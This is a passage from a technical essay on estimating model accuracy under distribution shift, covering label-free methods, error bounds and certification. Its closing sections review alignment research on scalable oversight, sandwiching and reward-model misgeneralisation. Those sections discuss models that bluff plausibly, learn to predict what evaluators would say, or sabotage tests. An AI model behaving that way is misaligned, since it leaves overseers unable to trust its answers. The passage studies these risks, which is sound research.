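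Test results also go out of date. Researchers had validated the COVID-19 model on 8,239 patients in London, with good results, but Riley and colleagues called for another test because vaccines and new treatments had since changed who became seriously ill. Estimating accuracy to within ±2 percentage points every three months would take about 3,460 labels a year. Checking only for a large drop takes fewer labels. If a model's accuracy used to be 90%, about 320 new labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%.

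A test set becomes less useful each time someone uses it to make a choice. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 865 examples, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 92% on average, by luck. Real versions of one model make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect, and Recht and colleagues found little sign of it on ImageNet. It is still safer to choose the model on one set of labelled examples and report its accuracy on another, which requires more labels.

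### Testing or training

A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans could also use them to train the model further. This can help a lot, as it did with the motor faults in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Testing only helps the hospital decide better whether and how to use the model, because it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

The value of a test depends on how uncertain the hospital is about the model. Suppose a good model would bring a benefit of 10 and a bad one would do harm of 60. If the model has an 80% chance of being good, using it untested has an expected value of $0.8\times10-0.2\times60=-4$, so the hospital should decline. A test that reliably distinguished good models from bad would let the hospital use the model only if it was good, which has an expected value of 8. If the chance is already 99%, the expected value is 9.3 without the test and 9.9 with it, so the test adds only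 0.6.

The first few hundred labels are therefore often most useful for testing, since they can reveal a serious failure. Reducing the uncertainty from ±2 points to ±1 takes about 2,600 more labels, which are probably more useful for training if the extra precision would not change the decision. The hospital can use them for training only if it can retrain the model. With a fixed model, such as the first version of Epic's, it can only decide whether to use the model and where to set the alert threshold.

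Cross-validation lets the hospital use the same labels for both testing and fine-tuning. It can hold out each fifth of its 1,000 scans in turn, fine-tune on the rest, and average the accuracy on the held-out scans. It can then fine-tune the final model on all 1,000. The average will probably slightly underestimate the final model's accuracy, because that model is trained on more data. As in the X-ray study, all scans of one patient must go into the same fifth.

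Labels from active testing need more care because they include an unusually large share of hard cases. That may make the labels useful for further training, but without weights, hard cases would be overrepresented in the training data. Once the hospital has retrained the model, the earlier estimate applies only to the old version, and the new one needs a test on labels that were not used to train it.

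## Estimating accuracy without labels

Label-free estimation predicts a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled inputs, usually with the help of labelled data from the training domain. A hospital might use it when it has plenty of unlabelled scans but cannot afford hundreds of expert labels. Estimation costs very little, but every method relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the new inputs.

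### Two hospitals with the same scans

If two hospitals' scans have exactly the same distribution, any estimate of a model's accuracy that uses only the scans and the model's outputs will be the same for both. But the model could be right 90% of the time at one hospital and, if every label were reversed, 10% of the time at the other. The estimate would then be badly wrong for at least one of them. A complete reversal is unrealistic, but a hospital that defines pneumonia more strictly creates a smaller version of the same problem.

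Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, suppose that the tester knows the training distribution $P_S(x,y)$ and the new input distribution $P_T(x)$ perfectly. They prove that, even then, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new domain is identifiable only if the tester's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P_T(y\mid x)$. If two remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already studied which assumptions about two domains a learner needs to train a model for the new one.

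Assuming either covariate shift or label shift makes it possible to determine a model's accuracy without new labels, but the two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia whenever a scan shows a certain shadow. At the old hospital, half the patients have pneumonia, and the shadow appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without it. At the new hospital, a smaller share of scans show the shadow.

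| | Old hospital | New hospital, if covariate shift | New hospital, if label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the shadow | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 50% | 35% | 10% |
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |

Under covariate shift, a patient with a shadow still has a 75% chance of pneumonia, and the model's accuracy has risen. Under label shift, shadows are still as common as before among patients with pneumonia and among those without, and the model's accuracy has fallen. The scans are equally consistent with both, but a hospital that knew its rate of pneumonia from another source could tell which was closer to the truth.

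### The classical bound

A tester might settle for an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the best-known limit. For any classifier $h$ in a chosen class,

$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda.$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error in the training domain, which the tester can measure on held-out labelled data, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error in the new domain. The distance term $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. The tester can estimate this term without labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T$ that any single classifier in the class achieves.

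The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$.

1. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the new domain at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than in the training domain.
3. In the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

The bound on error in the new domain is the sum of the training-domain error, the distance term and $\lambda$. If these are 5%, 10% and 3%, the error in the new domain is at most 18%.

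However, $\lambda$ includes an error in the new domain, so nobody can calculate it without labels from there. In the example of the two hospitals with identical scans, the distance is zero, but if one hospital's labels are the reverse of the other's, every classifier's errors in the two domains add up to 100%. Then $\lambda$ is 100%, and the bound holds but is useless. A tester who leaves out $\lambda$ because it is probably small is assuming that some classifier in the class does well in both domains.

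The distance term also often makes the bound useless. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) points out that this term reaches its maximum whenever the class can perfectly distinguish the two domains. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a scan's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. For a class that includes such a network, the bound allows an error of nearly 100%, even if the model works equally well at both hospitals.

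### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting reuses the labelled examples from the training domain but gives more weight to the kinds that are common in the new one. The estimated error is

$$\hat\epsilon_T=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\ne y_i],\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. In the example above, scans with the shadow get a weight of 36/60 = 0.6 and scans without it a weight of 64/40 = 1.6, which gives the 83% accuracy in the covariate shift column. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of label frequencies instead.

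The formula requires covariate shift, and every kind of input in the new domain must also occur in the training domain. Reweighting the old scans cannot make up for a kind of scan that is missing from them, so the method can handle a changed mix of familiar inputs but not extrapolation.

Large weights also reduce precision. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 labelled scans came from portable machines, but 60% of scans at the new hospital are portable. At 90% accuracy, weighting the labelled scans to match the new hospital widens the 95% confidence interval from ±1.3 to ±3.6 percentage points, because the 100 portable scans then receive 60% of the total weight.

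Estimating the density of whole images is very hard, so practical versions weight examples by a simpler summary, such as the model's confidence. When Garg and colleagues tested one such version, its estimates were off by 4.3 percentage points on average for satellite images, but by 31.5 points on a test with new kinds of object within familiar classes.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same change in inputs can need opposite treatment. The paper's model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, customers became less active. In another, they behaved as before, but a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of them. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations the model predicts with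 the share of its predicted cancellations that are correct.

| What changed | Assuming no change in score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one and assumes that the label has stayed the same. That assumption holds when a recording fault has changed the inputs, but not when customers have really lost interest. Importance weighting can handle a real loss of interest but not a recording fault, and when the fault occurred it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose recording which steps of the pipeline fail and reproducing those failures on old labelled data. This is a good way to get information missing from the inputs, but only for faults that somebody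 has thought to record.

### Counting confident predictions

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If the model is calibrated, so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But a model calibrated on old data is often no longer calibrated in a new domain, where networks tend to be overconfident.

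Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to sort predictions into two groups:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out labelled data from the training domain.
2. Find the threshold that puts the same share of those examples above it.
3. Estimate accuracy in the new domain as the share of new examples above the threshold.

Suppose the model gets eight of ten held-out scans right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.66 and 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 matches this accuracy because eight scans are above it, though the two below need not be the two the model got wrong. Ten scans from the new hospital have confidences of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60 and 0.55. Six are above 0.7, so the estimated accuracy at the new hospital is 60%, whereas averaging the confidences gives 77%.

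The assumption is that the threshold that matched the error rate in the training domain will also match the error rate in the new domain. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple case with one genuine and one spurious feature, where only the reliability of the spurious feature changes. All the errors and low-confidence predictions occur on examples where the spurious feature indicates the wrong label. If such examples become twice as common, both counts double and still match. But if the examples with the strongest genuine feature are missing from the new domain, the method can overestimate accuracy.

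In their experiments, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points for natural shifts of ImageNet and 2.7 points for satellite images. The estimates were much worse when the new domain contained unfamiliar kinds of object within familiar classes, as when a model trained on some breeds of dog is tested on others. Average errors on four such tests ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. These tests are the closest of the group to extrapolation, and the other methods did even worse on them.

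### When confidence misleads

A model can be confident because it puts nearly everything in the same few classes. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured how widely predictions spread across the classes. They compared how well 12 label-free scores tracked true accuracy across many shifted test sets. Scores based only on confidence did well on CIFAR-10 and corrupted ImageNet pictures, but for some networks they did less well on photographs of bird species and pictures with three-dimensional changes.

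The most robust score was the nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities, which has one row per input and one column per class. After scaling, the score is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes are predicted equally often. It is 0.32 if a ten-class model confidently gives the same answer every time. A good model can also score low when one class really is much more common, because most of its answers should then be the same. Deng and colleagues found that scores of this type work less well when classes are severely imbalanced.

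Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that class imbalance tends to make models overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single confidence correction for all classes can worsen the mismatch between them. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class on labelled data from the training domain.

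Calibrating each class also lets us estimate measures other than accuracy, such as the share of true cases a model detects. Suppose a model flags 100 patients whose average calibrated risk is 60%, and doesn't flag 900 whose average is 2%. We would expect 60 true cases among the flagged patients and 18 among the rest, so the model detects about 77% of cases. MOVAL was tested on six tasks with 6,572 settings, mainly shifts in how natural and medical images were acquired. It reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification and by more than half in segmentation, where a model outlines a region such as a lesion. But the corrections come from the training domain, and a new scanner could change the calibration of each class.

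Radar detectors must separate targets from clutter, the echoes from the surroundings. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, show that confidence-based estimates tend to understate the detector's error when the clutter changes. Average confidence does not account for the detector predicting one class too often.

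Their alternative compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. If 10% of the training echoes were targets and the detector now confidently reports targets in 30%, the method treats the extra 20 percentage points as errors. On a public set of measured radar data, it consistently beat the other label-free methods they tried. But if targets have really become more common, the method would count correct detections as errors.

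### Agreement between models

When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and counting these disagreements requires no labels. One simple method is to train the same network twice from different random starting points and use the rate of disagreement as the estimated error. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the estimate was off by about 6 points on natural shifts of ImageNet and 24 points on shifted handwritten digits. Zang and colleagues note that networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes, which do not show up as disagreement.

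In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a less direct but much more accurate way to use agreement. The method builds on accuracy on the line, but finds the slope without labels from the new domain. They plotted how often pairs of networks agree in the new domain against how often they agree in the original one. These agreement rates also form a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line when both are plotted on the probit scale.

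| New domain | Slope: accuracy, agreement | Intercept: accuracy, agreement | $R^2$: accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.952, 0.954 | −0.163, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.946, 0.972 | −0.309, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.768, 0.839 | −0.287, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700, 0.411 | −0.037, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |
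| Tumour slides | 0.373, 0.381 | 0.046, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

To estimate a model's accuracy, a tester fits the agreement line on unlabelled data and applies it to the model's accuracy in the training domain. For a satellite model that is 84.1% accurate in the training domain, or 1 on the probit scale, the agreement line gives $0.954-0.121=0.833$, or 79.8% accuracy, compared with 78.5% from the accuracy line. The slopes differ more on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line would give an estimate of 92.7% for a model with 97.7% accuracy on the original test, compared with 89.4% from the accuracy line.

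The method's average error was at most 2 points on datasets where the agreement rates formed a clear line. The agreement rates can also warn the tester, without labels, that the method may fail. On the tumour slides and wildlife photographs, where accuracy does not follow a tight line, agreement doesn't either. However, the slopes match only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues know of no prior reason to expect them to match. The warning also can't detect every failure. The networks would agree equally often at the two hospitals with identical scans, so even a perfect agreement line would give a badly wrong estimate for the hospital with reversed labels.

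An outside model might make different mistakes from the tested model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on a wide variety of images and captions, as the outside model. Its method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the tested model's typical confidence. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how closely the tested model matches this average. Finally, it converts the result into an error rate using a threshold from labelled training-domain data, much as ATC does.

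FRAP's average error was 6.53 points across natural and artificial shifts of digits, everyday photographs and satellite images, compared with 6.72 for the next best method. It was the best on 6 of 18 datasets. With a different outside model, SigLIP, its average error was 7.32. These results give little reason to prefer an outside reference in general. It would probably help most on everyday photographs, which CLIP handles well, and least on specialised images such as tumour slides.

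### Learning to predict accuracy

Another approach is to train a second model, an evaluator, to estimate the accuracy of the first. Each of the evaluator's training examples describes how a dataset differs from a model's training data, and is labelled with the model's true accuracy on that dataset. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models the evaluator has not seen. Its evaluator learns from a pool of reference models, and a short list of numbers represents what is particular to each one.

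They tested it on image classification and on turning questions into database queries, and report that its estimates closely follow true performance. They created most of the distribution shifts artificially to get enough of them. For the image task, a generative model edited photographs to change the lighting, materials, camera, background or weather, and a filter removed pictures that no longer fitted their label. For the database task, they varied the databases, queries and wording of the questions.

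An evaluator trained on shifted datasets to predict a model's accuracy is itself a supervised model with its own training domain, so its accuracy on a new kind of shift is uncertain for the same reasons as any other model's. If it is trained only on edits that preserve the label, it cannot learn to detect that a hospital defines a disease differently.

### Looking for a plausible worst case

The estimates above are often too optimistic, so Rosenfeld and Garg developed an upper bound on error that is much tighter than the classical one. It considers only the model under test, not every pair of classifiers. Let $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ be the rates at which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree in the training domain and the new one. Their *disagreement discrepancy* is

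$$\Delta(h,h')=\epsilon_T(h,h')-\epsilon_S(h,h').$$

If $h'$ is the true rule, disagreement with it is simply error, so $\Delta$ is exactly how much the model's error rises in the new domain. Nobody knows the true rule there, so the method trains a *critic*, a simple classifier that agrees with the model as much as possible on training-domain inputs and disagrees as much as possible on new ones. The assumption is that the true rule makes the model's error rise by no more than the critic does. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

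$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}},$$

where hats mark values measured on held-out samples of $n_S$ and $n_T$ inputs. Suppose the model's error in the training domain is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of training-domain inputs and 18% of new ones. The discrepancy is 15 points. With 5,000 inputs from each domain and $\delta=1\%$, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the error is at most 29.8%.

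The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to agree with the model on the original data and disagree with it on the new data, whereas the true rule is not chosen to do this. Critics are linear functions of the network's internal features or of its final scores, and earlier work suggests that such functions can be accurate even under large shifts. But the assumption fails if, for example, two hospitals have identical scans and reversed labels. No critic can then agree with the model at one hospital and disagree at the other, so the discrepancy is zero and the bound is far too low.

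Rosenfeld and Garg compared the methods on 11 image datasets, including satellite pictures, tumour slides and artificially corrupted images. In the table, a prediction is safe if the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average gap from true error | Safe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Bound, critic uses final scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
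| Bound, critic uses internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Bound from final scores, without the last term | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC's estimates were closer on average, but they overestimated accuracy 70% of the time. A hospital where an overestimate would do serious harm has good reason to accept a larger average error in exchange for fewer overestimates.

These figures exclude networks trained to make the two domains look alike in their internal features. Such training makes it harder for a critic to treat the domains differently, whether or not it makes the model more accurate. As Rosenfeld and Garg predicted, the bound was less reliable for these networks, and only 75% of its predictions from final scores were safe.

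The bound also depends on finding a good critic. The number of disagreements does not change smoothly with the critic's weights, so training minimises a smooth loss instead of maximising disagreement directly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, minimising the original loss can fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data. A critic disagrees with the model if it scores any other class above the model's answer, but the original loss compares that answer's score with the average of all the others.

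Their replacement loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the critic gives to the model's answer. It produced a larger discrepancy than the original loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift, and a larger discrepancy gives a higher, safer bound. With either loss, however, the true error exceeded the bound more often than it should have at small values of $\delta$. These results are less reassuring than the original ones, possibly in part because the new tests also included networks trained to make the domains look alike.

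### Certify or decline

Testable learning with distribution shift allows the algorithm to decline when it cannot guarantee a low error. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it for a known class of rules. The learner gets examples labelled by some rule $f$ in the class, along with unlabelled inputs from the new domain. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier $\hat f$. Two conditions must each hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

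- *Soundness:* if the learner accepts, then $\Pr_{x\sim T}[\hat f(x)\ne f(x)]\le\epsilon$.
- *Completeness:* if the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold however the new inputs differ from the old ones. The definition avoids the impossibility result by assuming that $f$ gives the right labels in both domains. Without that assumption, the guarantee weakens to an error of $\epsilon$ plus a multiple of $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the dependence on $\lambda$. If the hospitals' scans are identical but their labels are reversed, the learner accepts, but its guarantee is useless because $\lambda$ is 100%.

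One algorithm compares the moments of the inputs in the two domains, which are averages of products of up to $k$ input variables, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2$. If the moments differ too much, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the labelled data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on average in the training domain must also be close in the new one. The proof also requires a polynomial just above the true rule and another just below it, with a small average gap between them.

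The number of moments grows quickly. With 100 input variables and products of up to four of them, there are about 4.6 million moments. For an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, products of just two pixels give about 1.26 billion.

Klivans and colleagues give reasonably efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, small decision trees and some logical formulas when the training inputs follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. For other classes, certification is much harder than ordinary learning. Ordinary algorithms can learn convex sets in $d$ dimensions in time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt d}$, but any certifying algorithm needs time that grows like $2^{d}$. Ignoring constants, when $d=100$ this raises the number of steps from about a thousand to about $10^{30}$.

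Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error in the new domain is at most

$$\min_{f}L_S(f)+\min_{f'}\big[L_S(f')+L_T(f')\big]+\epsilon,$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the errors in the two domains and both minima are over the chosen class of networks. The second minimum plays the part of $\lambda$. A mathematical shortcut, the kernel trick, compares the domains without listing every moment.

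For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the required precision. The training inputs must be bounded, and rare values must not dominate the averages. Deeper networks take longer, and there must also be a limit on how extreme the labels in the new domain can be.

These algorithms train their own predictor, which for Chandrasekaran and colleagues is essentially a polynomial regression, and guarantee that it does nearly as well as the best network in the class. They do not certify a network that a hospital already has. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the input distribution has not shifted at all. Two real hospitals never have exactly the same distribution, so an algorithm could meet the definition and still reject every time it was needed.

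### When an estimate can replace a test

A label-free estimate can replace a labelled test when there is independent reason to believe the assumption it relies on. Suppose a hospital starts sending more patients to portable X-ray machines, and it already has plenty of labelled portable scans from similar patients. The hospital knows what changed and has no reason to think the labels now mean something different, so importance weighting should be enough to estimate accuracy.

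An estimation method's good record on earlier shifts is also evidence that its estimates can be trusted on a new one, if the shifts are of the same kind. A company that installs a model at many hospitals could hide the labels from earlier sites, estimate the accuracy at each, and see how far off the estimates were. Rosenfeld and Garg tried something similar by adjusting ATC and other estimates until they were safe at a chosen rate on all but one dataset. On the remaining dataset, the adjusted estimates came fairly close to that rate but didn't reach it. For a hospital unlike the earlier ones, the company would need a wider margin for error or labels from that hospital.

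Accuracy estimates made without labels are good enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which of twenty hospitals to test first. For a decision that could harm patients, an estimate is not enough if the new domain contains unfamiliar kinds of input, the definition of the label may have changed, or a cue the model relies on may have reversed. In these cases, the estimate can warn of a problem but can't rule one out.

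Alarms can detect harmful shifts from few unlabelled examples. Marchant and colleagues used critics to detect such shifts in heart disease data, where the model predicts one of five levels of severity. The test's AUROC for telling shifted groups of patients from unshifted ones was 0.91 with 10 unlabelled patients and almost 1 with 50. This was a single dataset with a shift visible in the inputs, and the test could not detect a change that affected only the labels.

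The absence of an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe to use. An alarm is a good reason to label a random sample from the new domain, perhaps with prediction-powered inference so that fewer labels are needed.

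## Domains where reliable labels cannot be had

A hospital that distrusts a label-free estimate can pay radiologists to label a few hundred scans, but in some domains nobody can supply reliable labels at any realistic price. A developer may train a model on questions whose answers people can check, then use it on questions whose answers they can't, such as whether a long-term plan will work. Much of the thinking about this problem comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Alignment researchers expect to rely on models that know more than the people checking them.

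### Testable, analogous and neither

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor distinguishes three situations, according to how the behaviour that matters relates to behaviour that people can test.

In the first case, people can test the behaviour itself. Suppose a model predicts how a person would answer a question after thinking briefly. A tester can check any prediction by asking the person, though nobody will check them all. Taylor's criterion requires that a tester with ten candidate models, only one of them good, can end up with a model about as good as that one by asking some extra questions. Labelled tests in the new domain meet this criterion.

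In the second situation, people can test the model only on an analogous task. Suppose the model predicts what the person would conclude after ten weeks of thought. Paying people to think about a question for even two weeks is too expensive, so every test uses a shorter period. The user has to hope that a model that correctly predicts people's conclusions after a day and after a week will also do so for ten weeks.

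In the third, the tests are not even analogous to the use. Suppose an AI system has learned a concept of a paperclip, and its task is to make as many paperclips as possible. Testers can check whether the concept predicts what photographs of paperclips look like, but they learn little from this about whether the objects the system would build with some new technology would be paperclips. Taylor thinks human values raise the same problem, because a model can predict what people do without having learned what they value.

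The boundary between the first two situations depends partly on money, since someone could pay for ten weeks of thought. Distinguishing the second from the third requires judging which tasks are alike, and no test score can settle that.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is wary of relying on the second situation. One of his examples is a model trained on logical statements simple enough for people to check whether they are true, then used on statements too complex for people to check. He doubts that a learning algorithm will reliably generalise to a domain where nobody can tell whether it is doing so correctly. Taylor shares this doubt but thinks relying on such generalisation may prove necessary. The theory of extrapolation gives their doubt some support, because it bounds the error only under assumptions that the training data cannot confirm.

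People who can't tell whether an answer is correct may still be able to reject an absurd one. Suppose trainers can check a model's answers about a text's grammar and definitions, but not its answers about tone. They can still reward answers about tone that sound reasonable. This rules out models that talk nonsense about tone, but it doesn't separate truthful models from those that have learned to bluff. A comment on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* predicts that such training would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, and warns that it could mask the problem. The warning seems to apply to validation too, because the training removes the errors a checker would notice most easily.

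### Borrowing a domain that has answers

In 2023, a forum commenter proposed testing the training method in a similar domain where the answers are known. For example, a company that wants a model to do theoretical work on alignment, which is hard to grade, could first try its method on string theory without help from string theorists. It would then ask string theorists whether the model had reproduced important results. Repeating this in several domains, much as in leave-one-domain-out testing, would show how often the method works.

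This proposal lets the company test the method on the same powerful model it intends to use, so it doesn't have to assume that a method that works on a weak model also works on a strong one. But the test needs many domains, because even if a method succeeds in all of ten randomly chosen domains, the 95% upper limit on the share of such domains where it fails is still 26%. The domain of interest also differs from the tested ones in that nobody can mark its answers, so it can't be treated as another random draw.

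The commenter worries most that a model might learn to predict what the markers would say, given all the evidence available to them. Suppose the markers are wrong about 5% of questions in the test domains, in ways that a model can predict. A truthful model scores 95% and one that predicts the markers scores 100%, so cross-validation would select the wrong one. If the markers make no mistakes, both score 100%. In a domain where people would be wrong about 40% of questions, the model that predicts the markers would also be wrong about 40% without anyone knowing.

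What the markers would say is a spurious feature that is unusually hard to expose. A cue such as a hospital's X-ray machine can stop predicting the label at another hospital that has labels. But what the markers would say matches the label in every labelled domain, because the markers supply the labels, so adding more domains of the same kind can't expose it. The commenter thinks the danger is greater when developers train the whole model on these domains than when they use them only to choose between methods, because choosing involves much less search.

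Holding back some of the evidence from training can help. If five instruments measure the same outcome, a developer can train on some of them and use the others to check whether the model has learned to fool the first group. A model trained on all five may learn to fool all five. The commenter also excludes models that deliberately sabotage their tests. Once models are well beyond the best human experts, the commenter expects similar domains with known answers to run out.

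### Sandwiching

The experimental form of this idea is called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who grade the results only at the end. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise models more capable than they are.

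*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts adjust their approach until they believe the model's answers are reliable, and experts then judge whether they are. In the outer loop, researchers improve the general strategy and run the inner loop again. The aim is a strategy that works on the first attempt, because a domain without labels would have no experts to correct a failed one.

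Their own trial was simpler. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other covered stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
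|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Some checked its answers for inconsistencies by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation. They learned to trust its factual claims more than its long chains of reasoning.

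The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined confidence in its answer was 99%, the maximum allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right. In a domain without labels, the group would have had only its own confidence to judge those answers by.

The trial was also easier than a real task because Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could see which strategies worked. They also left out two of the ten participants, who had done better unaided than the model. This kept the model's ability above that of the non-experts, but made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help was useless. The model and the scores are now four years old, so the design is the lasting contribution. Sandwiching can detect a model that merely tells non-experts what they would believe, because the experts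 disagree with them, but it can't detect one that predicts what the experts would say.

### What reward models learned in place of the rule

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compares testing in analogous domains to testing an aircraft part in a wind tunnel. The paper presents 69 distribution shifts for reward models that pick which of two responses better follows an instruction. Developers use such models to train and monitor other models, including on instructions where human judgement is unreliable.

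Some of the shifts were simply large, and the reward models often handled them well. After learning to judge answers to Python programming problems, LLaMA-30B, a 2023 language model with about 30 billion parameters, judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. This looks like evidence that it had learned what following an instruction means.

Other shifts distinguished that rule from the alternatives. One instruction told the model to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though capitals would earn it $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the large shifts but not, on average, on these.

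The reward models tended to favour responses that resemble ordinary internet text. Clymer and colleagues compared LLaMA-30B with a policy of choosing whichever response was more predictable to an untuned language model. LLaMA-30B agreed with this policy on 70% of the new examples but chose the right response on only 66%. Predictable responses were usually right in training, which might explain why the model favoured them, but the two policies did not share noticeably more mistakes when predictability had been a better guide in training (correlation 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead, on evidence they consider weak, that models more easily learn features common in pretraining, such as an agreeable persona.

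They then compared ways of tuning the reward model on the 15 most challenging shifts, using

$$\text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T}.$$

$S$ is accuracy in the new domain after tuning on the old one, $Z$ is the accuracy of choosing the more predictable response, and $T$ is the accuracy the model can reach after tuning on examples like those in the new domain. Matching $T$ on every shift would give an average of 48%. Standard fine-tuning scored 4%, and the best method, mass mean shift, scored 12%. Mass mean shift takes the difference between the model's average internal activity on good and bad responses, and uses that direction to judge new ones.

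This comparison is somewhat unfair to standard fine-tuning, because Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly because it did poorly on them. Across all the large shifts, standard fine-tuning and mass mean shift tied at 7%. On the shifts designed to expose rival rules, mass mean shift scored 14% against 9%, but it was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15. Standard fine-tuning was better when training and test examples came from the same distribution (94% against 86%), so someone choosing between the methods with an ordinary held-out test would have picked the one that did worse on the benchmark.

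These results are for models from 2023, and current reward models may not make the same mistakes. As with every test of this kind, a model can also do well on all of the tasks by imitating human judgement. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a method that works on these tasks may fail where human judgement fails.

### Training on cases like the test

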